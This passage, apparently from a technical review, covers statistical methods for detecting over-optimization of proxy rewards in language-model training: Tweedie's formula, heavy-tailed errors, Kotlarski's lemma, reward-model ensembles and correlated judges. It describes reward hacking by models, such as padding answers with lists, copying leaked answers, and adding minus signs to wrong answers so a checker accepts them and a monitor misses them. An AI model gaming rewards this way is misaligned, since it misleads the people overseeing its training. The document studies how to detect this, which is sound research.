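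Liu and colleagues train a policy against the least favorable true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. Of the methods tested on a language model, theirs is the closest to the angle approach. It raised the gold reward from 15.97 for the reference policy to 16.32. Training with the chi-squared penalty from *Correlated Proxies* reached 16.51, but the penalty strength was chosen by looking at the true reward.

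Liu and colleagues also narrow the set of possible directions by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown, non-negative weights. In a traffic simulation, the features might be speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. In their epidemic simulation, the reference policy had a true reward of −12.01, the general method reached −11.01, and the version with this assumption reached −9.90. The assumption helped less in worst-case tests that included features missing from training. They did not use it for the language model, whose proxy and gold rewards were single scores with no separate features to weight.

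Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, apply a geometric idea to a model's weights instead of its behavior. They trained models on mathematical reasoning tasks and found that the main directions of the weight updates changed much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Restricting each update to directions taken from a clean reference delayed the use of shortcuts and better preserved task performance. The method needs no bound on the angle between proxy and true reward, but establishing that the reference is clean requires knowledge of the true objective.

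## Assuming a known distribution of the error

Bounds on the correlation or the angle limit how far a proxy can stray from the true reward, but not which outputs it misjudges. A developer could instead assume that the errors follow a particular distribution. Write the proxy score of an output as

U = V + X,

where V is the true reward and X is the error. Every proxy fits this equation, because X is just the difference between the two. The real assumptions are that X is independent of V, so that good and bad outputs have the same distribution of errors, and that the developer knows this distribution.

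The result depends mainly on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0, and *light-tailed* otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and an error above 8 standard deviations is about 50 billion times rarer than one above 4. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed, so doubling a large error makes it only about eight times rarer.

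### Normal errors

Suppose that X is normal with mean 0 and known variance σ². Let p be the density of the proxy scores, which the developer can estimate without any true labels. *Tweedie's formula* then gives the average true reward of all outputs with a proxy score of s:

E[V | U = s] = s + σ² (log p)′(s).

The formula follows from differentiating p(s), the density of the proxy scores. This density is the average, over all true rewards V, of the error's normal density at s − V. Differentiating the normal density with respect to s multiplies it by (V − s)/σ², so p′(s) = p(s) × (E[V | U = s] − s)/σ². Since p′(s)/p(s) = (log p)′(s), rearranging gives E[V | U = s] = s + σ²(log p)′(s). For example, if the proxy scores are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, then (log p)′(s) = −s. With σ² = 0.2, outputs that score 3 have an average true reward of 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.4.

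Statisticians use Tweedie's formula to correct selection bias. Bradley Efron explains in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) that the largest of many noisy estimates probably overstate the quantities they measure. Likewise, the proxy score of a best-of-n winner probably overstates its true value. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a version of this correction for genetics, where researchers select the gene variants with the largest measured effects.

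Once the developer knows the average true reward at every score, they can calculate it for best-of-n at every n. Proxy data therefore identify the whole curve. However, the curve has no turning point, because the slope of the average true reward is

Var(V | U = s)/σ²,

which is never negative. A higher score never goes with a lower average true reward, so another draw never does harm. The developer can still use the curve to decide when the gain from another draw no longer justifies the computing cost.

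The developer doesn't need to know σ² to rule out a turning point. In the example, if σ² were 0.8, the average true reward at a score of 3 would be 0.6 instead of 2.4, but the average would still rise with the score.

*An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) stresses that Tweedie's formula is an identity that holds when the true values have a genuine probability distribution. If the formula produces a falling curve, either the estimate of p is inaccurate or the assumption about the errors is wrong, so the developer has not found a peak. The assumption fails for a proxy whose scores lie between 0 and 1, because a normal error would sometimes push a score outside that range.

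Estimating p is hardest among the top scores. According to *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026), the error in the calculated average is σ² times the error in the estimated slope of log p. *Post-selection point and interval estimation of signal sizes in Gaussian samples* (2014) notes that density estimates have problems in the tails, where the correction uses them. Even 100,000 proxy scores include only about 100 from the top thousandth, but more are easy to collect.

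### Errors that rule out a peak

The same conclusion holds for any independent error with a *log-concave* density, meaning the graph of its logarithm never bends upwards. Normal, exponential, logistic and uniform distributions all have this property. So does the Laplace distribution, which is two exponential distributions back to back.

The reason is easiest to see when V is either 0 for a wrong answer or 1 for a right one. Let f be the density of the error. An answer with score s is either right with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s, so

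odds that it is right = (odds before scoring) × f(s − 1)/f(s).

The logarithm of the last factor is the drop in log f between s − 1 and s. If log f is concave, this drop never shrinks as s increases, so a higher score never lowers the odds. Gui and colleagues proved that if an independent error has a log-concave distribution, the average true reward never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of V. They also proved that without log-concavity, there is some pair of possible true rewards for which the average falls as the score rises over some range.

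A turning point in best-of-n therefore requires errors that depend on the true reward or have a density that is not log-concave. A developer who knows that neither is the case can rule out a peak without knowing anything else about the error distribution.

The far tail determines what happens at very large n. Suppose that half of all answers are right.

- With normal errors, f(s − 1)/f(s) grows without limit, and the winner becomes almost certain to be right.
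- With Laplace errors of scale 1, the ratio levels off at e, so the winner's chance of being right approaches 73 percent.
- With Student t errors, the ratio returns to 1, so the winner's chance of being right falls back to 50 percent.

Gui and colleagues proved corresponding limits for any bounded true reward. Only in the Student t case must the curve eventually turn down.

### Finding the peak when the error distribution is known

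If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent, and the developer knows their exact distribution, proxy data can identify the peak itself. The method is *deconvolution*, which removes the known error distribution from the distribution of proxy scores. It uses the characteristic function φ(t), the average of e^(itU) for the proxy scores and similarly for V and X. Because V and X are independent,

φ_U(t) = φ_V(t) × φ_X(t).

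The developer estimates φ_U from the proxy scores and divides it by the known φ_X. This works unless φ_X is 0 over a whole range of t. The quotient determines the distribution of V. The distributions of V and X together give the average true reward at every proxy score, and therefore the best n.

Gui and colleagues, for example, calculated the peak when half of the answers are right and the errors follow a Student t distribution. The peak is at n = 5 with 1 degree of freedom, at n = 11 with 3 degrees of freedom (whether the scale of the errors is 1 or 3), and between n = 22 and n = 24 with 5 degrees of freedom.

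Deconvolution can converge extremely slowly. With N proxy scores, the estimate of φ_U is off by about 1/√N. If the error X is standard normal, φ_X(t) = e^(−t²/2), which falls below 1/√N once t exceeds √(log N). Beyond that point, dividing by φ_X mostly magnifies noise. This limit on t determines the finest detail the developer can recover. It is 3.7 with a million scores and 5.3 with a trillion, so a million times more data makes the recoverable detail only 1.4 times finer. Laplace errors are easier, because φ_X shrinks more slowly. With a scale of 1, the limit is about 32 with a million scores and 1,000 with a trillion.

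Fortunately, locating the peak doesn't require the full distribution of V. The average error at score s, multiplied by p(s), has the Fourier transform

−i × [φ_X′(t)/φ_X(t)] × φ_U(t).

Dividing φ_X′ by φ_X cancels most of the tiny factor that causes the trouble. For normal errors the ratio is −σ²t, which again gives Tweedie's formula. For Student t errors with 3 degrees of freedom, its absolute value never exceeds √3. *Polynomial Log-Marginals and Tweedie's Formula* (2025) credits Polson with extending the formula to general additive errors in 1991.

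The greater difficulty is knowing the error distribution. Changing its degrees of freedom from 3 to 5 roughly doubles the best n in the example by Gui and colleagues. Proxy scores give only the sum of V and X, so to measure the errors the developer would need either true labels or a second proxy with independent errors.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Developers who use reinforcement learning usually add a penalty for KL divergence to keep the model close to the reference policy, where the proxy is more reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found that this penalty may fail to protect the true reward if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

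Suppose that errors under the reference policy follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs can raise the average error by about 15 with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the reference policy. A policy that produces errors above a million in one of every 100,000 outputs can achieve the same increase with only 0.0003 nats. If the errors were standard normal instead, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats could raise the average by at most 0.024.

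Kwa and colleagues proved that when a proxy reward is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. Their result covers language models, where each step adds a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true reward is light-tailed, a small KL divergence can barely change its average. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward stays near its starting level, which they call *catastrophic Goodhart*. This result doesn't require the errors to be independent of the true reward.

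The theorem proves that such policies exist but does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, which might also increase the true reward. They are more worried about training that keeps the KL divergence near a fixed target, because the policy could then raise its proxy reward by making rare errors more extreme while the quality of its ordinary outputs falls.

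They also proved that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks to zero. That policy reweights outputs by e^(λU) = e^(λV) × e^(λX), where λ grows as the penalty weakens. Because X is independent of V, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the average true reward rises with λ at a rate equal to the variance of V under the new policy.

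This argument holds for any λ that keeps the average of e^(λU) finite, even if the error density isn't log-concave. An independent, light-tailed error can therefore cause a temporary fall under best-of-n but not along this ideal path of reinforcement learning. With heavy-tailed errors, that average is infinite for every λ above 0, so no best policy exists.

### When value and error change places

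Kwa and colleagues also considered an optimizer that picks at random among outputs scoring at least t, which is similar to best-of-n with a large n. They proved one theorem for heavy-tailed errors and one for light-tailed errors, assuming in both cases that V and X are independent and V has a finite mean.

- The average true reward returns to its starting level as t grows if X is *subexponential* and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter. Subexponential is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and means that when the sum of two errors is huge, one of them almost always accounts for it. The tail of V is light enough if tᵏ × P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to 0 for some k > 1.
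- The average true reward grows without limit if P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to 0 and V has no upper limit.

A single pair of distributions satisfies both sets of conditions. Let A and B be independent, where A follows a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and B is standard normal. The proxy score is A + B. In one world A is the true reward and B is the error, and in the other the roles are reversed. The distribution of proxy scores is identical in both worlds because the sum is the same.

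If A is the true reward, Tweedie's formula applies with σ² = 1, and the average true reward at score s is s + (log p)′(s). If B is the true reward, the average true reward is the rest of the score, −(log p)′(s). This average rises to about 1.0 at a score of 3.3, then falls roughly as 4/s. The table gives the averages for best-of-n.

| n | Average proxy score | True reward if V = A | True reward if V = B |
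|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 22 | 4.01 | 3.13 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 6.62 | 5.90 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 30.2 | 30.0 | 0.16 |

More sampling always helps if V = A, but if V = B, the true reward peaks near n = 22 and then falls back towards zero. A developer can see that the proxy scores are heavy-tailed, but can't tell whether the extreme scores come from exceptional outputs or extreme errors. Knowing the correlation between proxy and true reward wouldn't help either, because it can be the same in both cases. If A is divided by √3, so that both parts have a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.71 whether V is A or B.

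Even a developer who knew that the errors were heavy-tailed and the true reward wasn't wouldn't know where the true reward peaked. Gui and colleagues simulated true rewards spread evenly over a fixed range and added independent Student t errors. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the peak moved from n = 12 to n = 32 as the correlation between proxy and true reward increased from 0.5 to 0.95. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak was at n = 128. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true reward was still rising at n = 512, the largest n they tested, although in theory it must eventually fall.

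They also proved that mixing any share of sufficiently heavy-tailed errors into normal errors eventually brings the true reward back to its starting level. A smaller share only delays the fall, so the true reward may still peak later even if a finite sample of errors looks normal.

### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same additive model to distinguish optimization that becomes useless from optimization that does harm. They look at the correlation between the proxy and the true reward among only the highest-scoring outputs. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if this correlation drops to about zero and *strong* if it becomes negative.

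For a true reward V spread evenly between 0 and 1, exponential errors produce the weak form. When an exponential error exceeds a threshold, the expected excess is the same whatever the threshold. Above a certain score, a higher score therefore gives no more information about V, and the true reward levels off. With an average error of 0.1, it levels off at 0.90. Errors that follow a power law, such as those whose probability of exceeding x shrinks like 1/x³, produce the strong form, in which the true reward rises and then falls back to its starting average.

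When the true reward and the error both follow power laws and the true reward has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes an excellent guide to the best outputs. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top outputs turns negative.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a fraction of outputs smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and true reward. A correlation of 0.99 would justify selecting the top 14 percent, or an n of about 7. Selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

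This is a warning about heavy-tailed errors, not a general way to find the peak. With independent normal errors, no amount of selection does harm. In one of their examples with two power laws, the formula gives a limit of one output in 256, but the strong form appeared only when they selected about one in 4 million.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a *benign* form, in which the correlation among top outputs goes to zero but the true reward keeps rising. This happens with independent normal errors. They also allow V and X to depend on each other while following a joint normal distribution. The average true reward is then a straight line in the proxy score, with slope

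(Var(V) + Cov(V, X))/Var(U).

The true reward therefore either rises throughout or falls throughout, with no peak in between. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that V varies more than X, which makes the slope positive. Without that assumption, the slope could be negative, and the proxy scores wouldn't show it.

### Measuring the tails of real proxies

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores were approximately normal for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but harder to classify for 30,000 strings of random tokens. The researchers also searched for token sequences with very high scores. If 1 percent of a model's outputs were the best sequence they found, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Starling therefore showed little sign of the errors that catastrophic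 Goodhart requires, which are extreme and can be reached with little KL divergence.

These measurements describe the proxy U, not the error X. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed proxy strongly suggests light-tailed errors, because two heavy tails would have to cancel for the sum to be light-tailed. They also acknowledge that a stronger search might find higher scores.

More recent work shows that tail measurements can easily mislead. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) studied the scores that a toxicity classifier gave to text from four language models. The tail index is positive for heavy tails, about 0 for exponential-like tails and negative for tails with an upper limit. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the index was 0.907 without noise and 0.916 with it.

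Even the high values in the larger sample were misleading, because the classifier's scores are probabilities between 0 and 1. After Zhou converted them to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, the tail index for the four models was between −0.18 and 0. The conversion doesn't change the order of the outputs, so best-of-n would pick the same ones on either scale. The tail index of a proxy's scores can therefore change greatly without moving the turning point.

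*Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses a tail index to decide how cautiously to select an answer for each prompt. It estimates the index from the highest proxy scores with the Hill estimator, which averages how far the largest values exceed a cutoff on a logarithmic scale. This may improve selection in practice, but as the example with A and B shows, the same scores can come from a world with or without a peak.

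### Errors that depend on the true reward

If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, reinforcement learning shouldn't over-optimize it. Yet Gao and colleagues measured clear peaks, past which further optimization did harm. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on the true reward. Outputs that exploit a reward model's mistakes may also tend to be bad.

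Normal errors can produce a peak if they are more variable for worse outputs. Gui and colleagues simulated this case, with errors that were normal at every level of true reward. With a correlation of 0.5, the true reward peaked at n = 4, and by n = 512 it was below that of a randomly chosen output. With a correlation of 0.8, it peaked at n = 32. The highest scores come mostly from the worst outputs because their errors vary the most.

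Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of true reward. The true reward V is standard normal, and the proxy is exact except when V is between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with variance 4. The average true reward rises to about 0.91 at a proxy score of 1.7, then falls to about 0.29 near a score of 4, because most outputs with such high scores are mediocre ones with large errors. At extreme scores the average climbs slowly towards 1, rather than going to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the mediocre outputs with a true reward near 1 need the smallest error to reach such scores.

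El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a more extreme case, in which the errors have the same mean and variance at every level of true reward but heavier tails for worse outputs. The true reward then falls without limit as optimization continues.

Dependence between the error and the true reward can also make the thickness of the error's tail irrelevant. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, outputs with a low true reward tend to have large errors, and the average true reward of the outputs that pass the score threshold falls to its minimum of zero as the threshold rises. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, but fewer outputs then pass a given threshold. Their formulas imply that the average true reward among the top fraction α of outputs is close to α for small α, however thick the tail is.

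If a reward model's errors are independent of the true reward, it must score a right answer above a wrong one at least half the time, whatever the error distribution, because both answers have the same distribution of errors and the right one has the higher true reward. A developer with true labels can check this. On the programming problems that Gui and colleagues tested, a 7-billion-parameter version of Starling scored the right answer higher only 39 percent of the time. Three other reward models that became harmful on these problems also did so less than half the time.

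The wrong programs that these models ranked highest were well formed, about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs, and more likely to include a description of what the function does. For these proxies, Tweedie's formula and deconvolution would have given wrong answers whatever error distribution the developer assumed, because both methods require the error to be independent of the true objective.

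## Using several proxies with independent errors

A developer who doesn't know the error distribution can sometimes learn it from a second proxy. Suppose two proxies score every output, with

U₁ = V + X₁ and U₂ = V + X₂,

where V is the true reward and X₁ and X₂ are the errors. If V, X₁ and X₂ are mutually independent, anything that the two scores have in common must come from V.

The simplest version of this idea uses the covariance of the two proxies' scores. Independent errors add nothing to the covariance, so Cov(U₁, U₂) = Var(V), the variance of the true reward. If each proxy has a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1, the true reward has a variance of 1, and so does each error. The developer can therefore tell, without any true labels, that half of each proxy's variance comes from the true reward.

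### Kotlarski's lemma

A result from 1967, Kotlarski's lemma, does the same for whole distributions. Kato, Sasaki and Ura (2018), in *Inference based on Kotlarski's Identity*, write it as a formula for the characteristic function of V:

φ_V(t) = exp( ∫₀ᵗ i·E[U₁e^(iτU₂)] / E[e^(iτU₂)] dτ ).

This works because of independence. If X₁ averages zero, the numerator contains E[V·e^(iτV)] × φ_X₂(τ), and the denominator is φ_V(τ) × φ_X₂(τ). The unknown φ_X₂ cancels, which leaves the slope of log φ_V. Integrating the slope from 0 to t gives log φ_V(t), and dividing each proxy's characteristic function by φ_V gives the distribution of its error.

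Besides mutual independence, the formula requires that the averages be finite, that X₁ average zero, and that the denominator never be zero. If the average of X₁ is unknown, the developer can recover the distributions only up to a shift, because adding 1 to every true reward and subtracting 1 from every error leaves both proxies unchanged. A shift moves the true reward curve up or down but doesn't change where it peaks.

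The condition on the denominator excludes, for example, errors spread evenly between two limits. *Kotlarski's lemma for dyadic models* (Franguridi and Moon, 2025) describes an extension that allows such errors and puts no similar condition on the true reward. The developer also needs both scores for each output. If the developer has only the lowest and highest of several scores, the errors in those two are dependent and the usual proof fails, although *A Tail-Geometric Approach to Kotlarski's Lemma with Order Statistics* (2026) gives other conditions that cover this case.

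With all three distributions, the developer can calculate the best n for either proxy, or for the average of both, in the same way as with deconvolution.

There is an easier way if the developer optimizes only U₁. They can pick winners with U₁ and score them with U₂, the held-out proxy. Because X₂ is independent of both V and X₁, selecting on U₁ doesn't change its average, so

average U₂ of the winners at n = R(n) + average of X₂.

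The last term is a constant, so the held-out scores peak where the true reward does. This works even if X₁ is heavy-tailed or depends on V, since only X₂ has to be independent.

In the previous section, a proxy was the sum of a heavy-tailed part A and a normal part B, and its scores could not show which part was the true reward. A held-out proxy with independent errors that average zero would show which one it was. Its average score for the winners would keep rising with n if A were the true reward, but would peak near n = 22 if B were.

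### When the proxies share an error

Now suppose that both errors contain the same component, with a variance of 0.5, while each proxy's total variance is still 2.

| Situation | Variance of true reward | Variance of shared error | Variance of each separate error | Variance of each proxy | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Shared error | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
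| More variable true reward | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

With a shared error, the covariance is 1.5, and a developer who assumes independent errors will conclude that true value accounts for three quarters of each proxy's variance, when it actually accounts for half. More data would not expose the mistake, because the case in the last row of the table has the same variances and covariance. If the shared error is independent of everything else, the two cases also have the same full joint distribution of scores, so Kotlarski's lemma gives the distribution of true reward plus shared error.

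An error shared by both proxies can hide a peak in the true reward. If B is the true reward and both proxies contain the error A, the held-out average for the winners keeps rising with n, even though the true reward falls after about n = 22.

More proxies don't help if they all share the same error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for any number of judges. Adding any function of the outputs that averages zero to the true quality, and subtracting it from every judge's error, changes neither the scores nor any measure of disagreement between the judges.

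### Three views of the same answer

Kotlarski's lemma also requires errors that are independent of the true reward, and several reward models did not meet this condition in the programming tests by Gui and colleagues. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) relaxes the condition. It estimates a classifier's error on unlabelled data from three *views*, which are separate sources of evidence about the true label. A view's errors may depend on the true label, but the three views must be independent of one another given that label.

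A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Three judges mark answers as right or wrong, and each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. If their accuracies are 90, 80 and 70 percent, the three pairs agree 74, 66 and 62 percent of the time. Write b for twice a judge's accuracy minus 1. Two judges then agree with probability (1 + b₁b₂)/2, so the agreement rates give b₁b₂ = 0.48, b₁b₃ = 0.32 and b₂b₃ = 0.24. Therefore

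b₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

which makes b₁ = 0.8 and the first judge's accuracy 90 percent. Two judges would not be enough, because 74 percent agreement is also what a perfect judge and a 74 percent accurate judge would produce.

Each view must also respond differently to different labels, since a judge who ignores the answer provides no evidence. The predictions as a whole must favour the correct labels, because judges with accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 percent would agree exactly as often as the three above. Steinhardt and Liang resolve this ambiguity by choosing the labelling that gives the lowest error, so the method swaps right and wrong if the judges mostly favour wrong answers.

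A developer could look for a turning point by estimating the judges' accuracies on reference outputs, optimizing one judge's score, and having another judge mark the winners right or wrong. If the second judge is 80 percent accurate and marks 68 percent of the winners right, then 80 percent of them are right, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Repeating this at each n traces the true curve, provided the second judge is no more likely to misjudge winners than other answers of the same quality.

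Steinhardt and Liang tested their method on images of handwritten digits. They built each image from three pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, which guaranteed three independent views. The estimated error stayed close to the real error even when they dimmed the test images to make them differ from the training images. They left open whether the method could work with partly dependent views. They also warned that a label may have subtypes, such as different ways of writing a 4, that make errors in the views correlated. A difficult question could similarly make the errors of a panel of judges correlated.

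### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers have combined reward models into ensembles, hoping that their errors would differ. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. They optimized the average of the five scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, and used a 7-billion-parameter model to supply the gold reward.

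With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, the ensembles reached a final gold reward up to about 30 percent higher than a single reward model did. The improvement reached about 75 percent when the researchers made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human raters. The gold reward never fell with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but it did fall with the plain average when some labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, all the ensembles still over-optimized unless the researchers added a KL penalty. A small KL penalty was enough for the lowest-score and disagreement-penalty methods, while a single reward model needed one 20 times larger and lost considerable gold reward.

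These five models shared their pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much that matters. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models, giving 25 for each task and model size. On a summarization task, a larger reward model rated the selected summaries above the unoptimized model's 90 percent of the time when an ensemble with different pretraining selected them, 87.3 percent when the ensemble shared its pretraining, and 85.3 percent when a single reward model selected them.

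The experiment also showed the shared error directly. When one reward model picked the winners, models with the same pretraining scored those winners higher than models with different pretraining did. A developer whose held-out judge was a model with the same pretraining as the proxy would therefore have overestimated the winners' quality.

Reward models with different pretraining still shared some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five kinds of reward hacking that all members of an ensemble rewarded. For example, lists made up about 8 percent of the assistant answers in the training data but about 50 percent of answers after reinforcement learning. Summaries doubled in length, and summaries optimized for factual accuracy left out numbers. The researchers suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their training data.

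When used as the evaluator, a separate language model that had not seen the preference data detected more hacking than the large reward model, which had been trained on the same data as the proxies.

### Judges from different developers

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models tend to favour text from the language model they were built on, whatever preference data they learned from. Two proxies with the same base model may therefore share this bias, which would make their errors correlated even if their preference data do not overlap.

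Language model judges from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human answers as the truth. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For k judges with average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

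k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

which here comes to 2.18. The judges were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 9.1 percent of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. Some of the questions were ambiguous, so the human majority may not always have been right. However, a test with clearer answers gave a similar equivalent number, 1.99.

Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's accuracy without labels by assuming the same kind of independence that Steinhardt and Liang assume. It was right on 70.7 percent of the questions, compared with 72.0 percent for a simple majority vote.

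More accurate judges can make more correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger error correlation among more accurate models, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern in newer judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adjusting for question difficulty barely changed the correlation among the leading models.

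Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of a leading model and a weaker one. This is encouraging, but they needed true labels to measure it, and a low correlation on ordinary outputs is weak evidence about the outputs an optimizer finds. Suppose the true reward and each proxy's separate error have a variance of 1, and one output in 10,000 contains a trick that adds 10 points to both proxies. The correlation between the errors is then only about 0.01. But at n = 10,000, best-of-n selection on one proxy picks an output with the trick about 63 percent of the time, and the held-out proxy overrates that output by the same 10 points.

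Even with several different evaluators, further training can start to do harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, using as the reward the average verdict of four evaluators from different model families, one of which was the model itself. The model's accuracy first improved and then declined, while the average verdict kept improving.

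### What agreement and disagreement allow a developer to conclude

If two proxies use the same scale, the true reward cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, leaving the difference between their errors, X₁ − X₂. A gap of 2 points therefore means that at least one proxy is wrong by 1 point or more, but it doesn't show which one. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, a developer's estimate of the true curve could depend heavily on which judge they held out. Such disagreements can still help a developer choose which outputs to send to a trusted judge.

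The average score can be more accurate when the proxies disagree more. If ten proxies have the error variances from the table above and their errors are independent, the average score has an error variance of 0.1, and the scores for a given output have an average variance of 0.9. With the shared error, the error variance of the average score is 5.5 times as large, at 0.55, while the average variance among the scores is half as large, at 0.45.

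Agreement between proxies shows only that their separate errors are small. To draw a conclusion about the true reward, the developer also needs a limit on the error the proxies share. Suppose the covariance between two proxies is 1.5, and their shared error is independent of the true reward and has a variance of at most 0.5. The variance of the true reward then lies between 1 and 1.5.

A similar limit can narrow down where the peak is. Suppose that, apart from a constant, the held-out proxy's average for the winners is within ε of their average true reward at every n. Then, by the earlier argument for bounded errors, the peak must lie where the held-out average is within 2ε of its maximum. Like the earlier bounds, ε has to come from true labels or from knowledge of how the proxies work. Afrin and Shihab consider independence most credible when two measures work in different ways, such as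 a program that checks the final answer and a learned judge.

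## Warning signals that use no true labels

A developer can look for signs of over-optimization in the model being trained or in the proxy itself, without adding a second proxy. Several methods do this, and some detect reward hacking quite accurately in tests. But changing only the true reward would leave the signal the same, so each method needs an assumption that links the signal to the true reward.

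Many of these signals measure how far outputs have moved from what the reference policy normally produces. They can show that outputs have become unusual, but a developer who stops optimizing when a signal crosses its warning threshold also assumes that the true reward has begun to fall.

A detector that flags unusually high proxy scores can flag outputs at the same rate whether or not optimization is doing harm. Suppose it flags any output whose proxy score would be in the top 1 percent of reference outputs. Under best-of-n, it flags a share 1 − 0.99ⁿ of the selected outputs, which reaches one half at n = 69. If the top 1 percent of outputs are worthless and the proxy is accurate for the rest, the true reward has by then risen from 0.49 to 0.81 and fallen back to 0.49. If the proxy is accurate for every output, the true reward is 0.99 and still rising.

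Successful optimization often makes outputs unusual. If the reference policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a policy that always solves it has a KL divergence from the reference of at least log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

### A limit on KL divergence

The simplest alarm is a fixed limit on KL divergence, taken from earlier runs, such as the 10 nats that OpenAI reported. This assumes that harm begins at about the same divergence in the new run. In the example above, the divergence at n = 69 is 3.2 nats in both worlds.

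If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, a very small KL limit guarantees that little of it can be lost. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected true reward can differ from the reference policy's by at most √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, it can rise or fall by at most 0.1. From 2 nats upwards, the bound is at least 1, so it rules out nothing.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, compared the KL divergence of two models trained on mathematics problems. The prompts for only one model contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number, and that model learned to hack by copying it. The divergence rose similarly in both runs, so a fixed limit would have stopped the model that didn't hack at about the same point as the one that did.

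Outputs can also improve as they become more unusual. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that keeps updating the reward model during training. R2M moved the policy further from its reference than ordinary training did, but it also produced better results. On a benchmark where a language model compares answers, the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was 22.6 percent before training, 30.2 percent after ordinary training and 38.2 percent with R2M. A KL limit based on the ordinary run could have prevented some of this gain.

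The opposite happened in another experiment by Wang and colleagues. The program that checked answers accepted any negative number. One problem was to count the ways to arrange seven books under certain restrictions. The model worked through it normally, reached 115,200 (the right answer is 48) and put a minus sign in front. A 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the reasoning often missed such cases because the reasoning looked almost the same as in honest answers.

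### Outliers inside a reward model

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unusual answers inside a reward model. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a list of numbers, 128 or 256 of them in the experiments. Its training objective favors keeping information that predicts human preferences and discarding the rest. The detector works as follows:

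1. Compress a set of answers from the reference policy, and calculate their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
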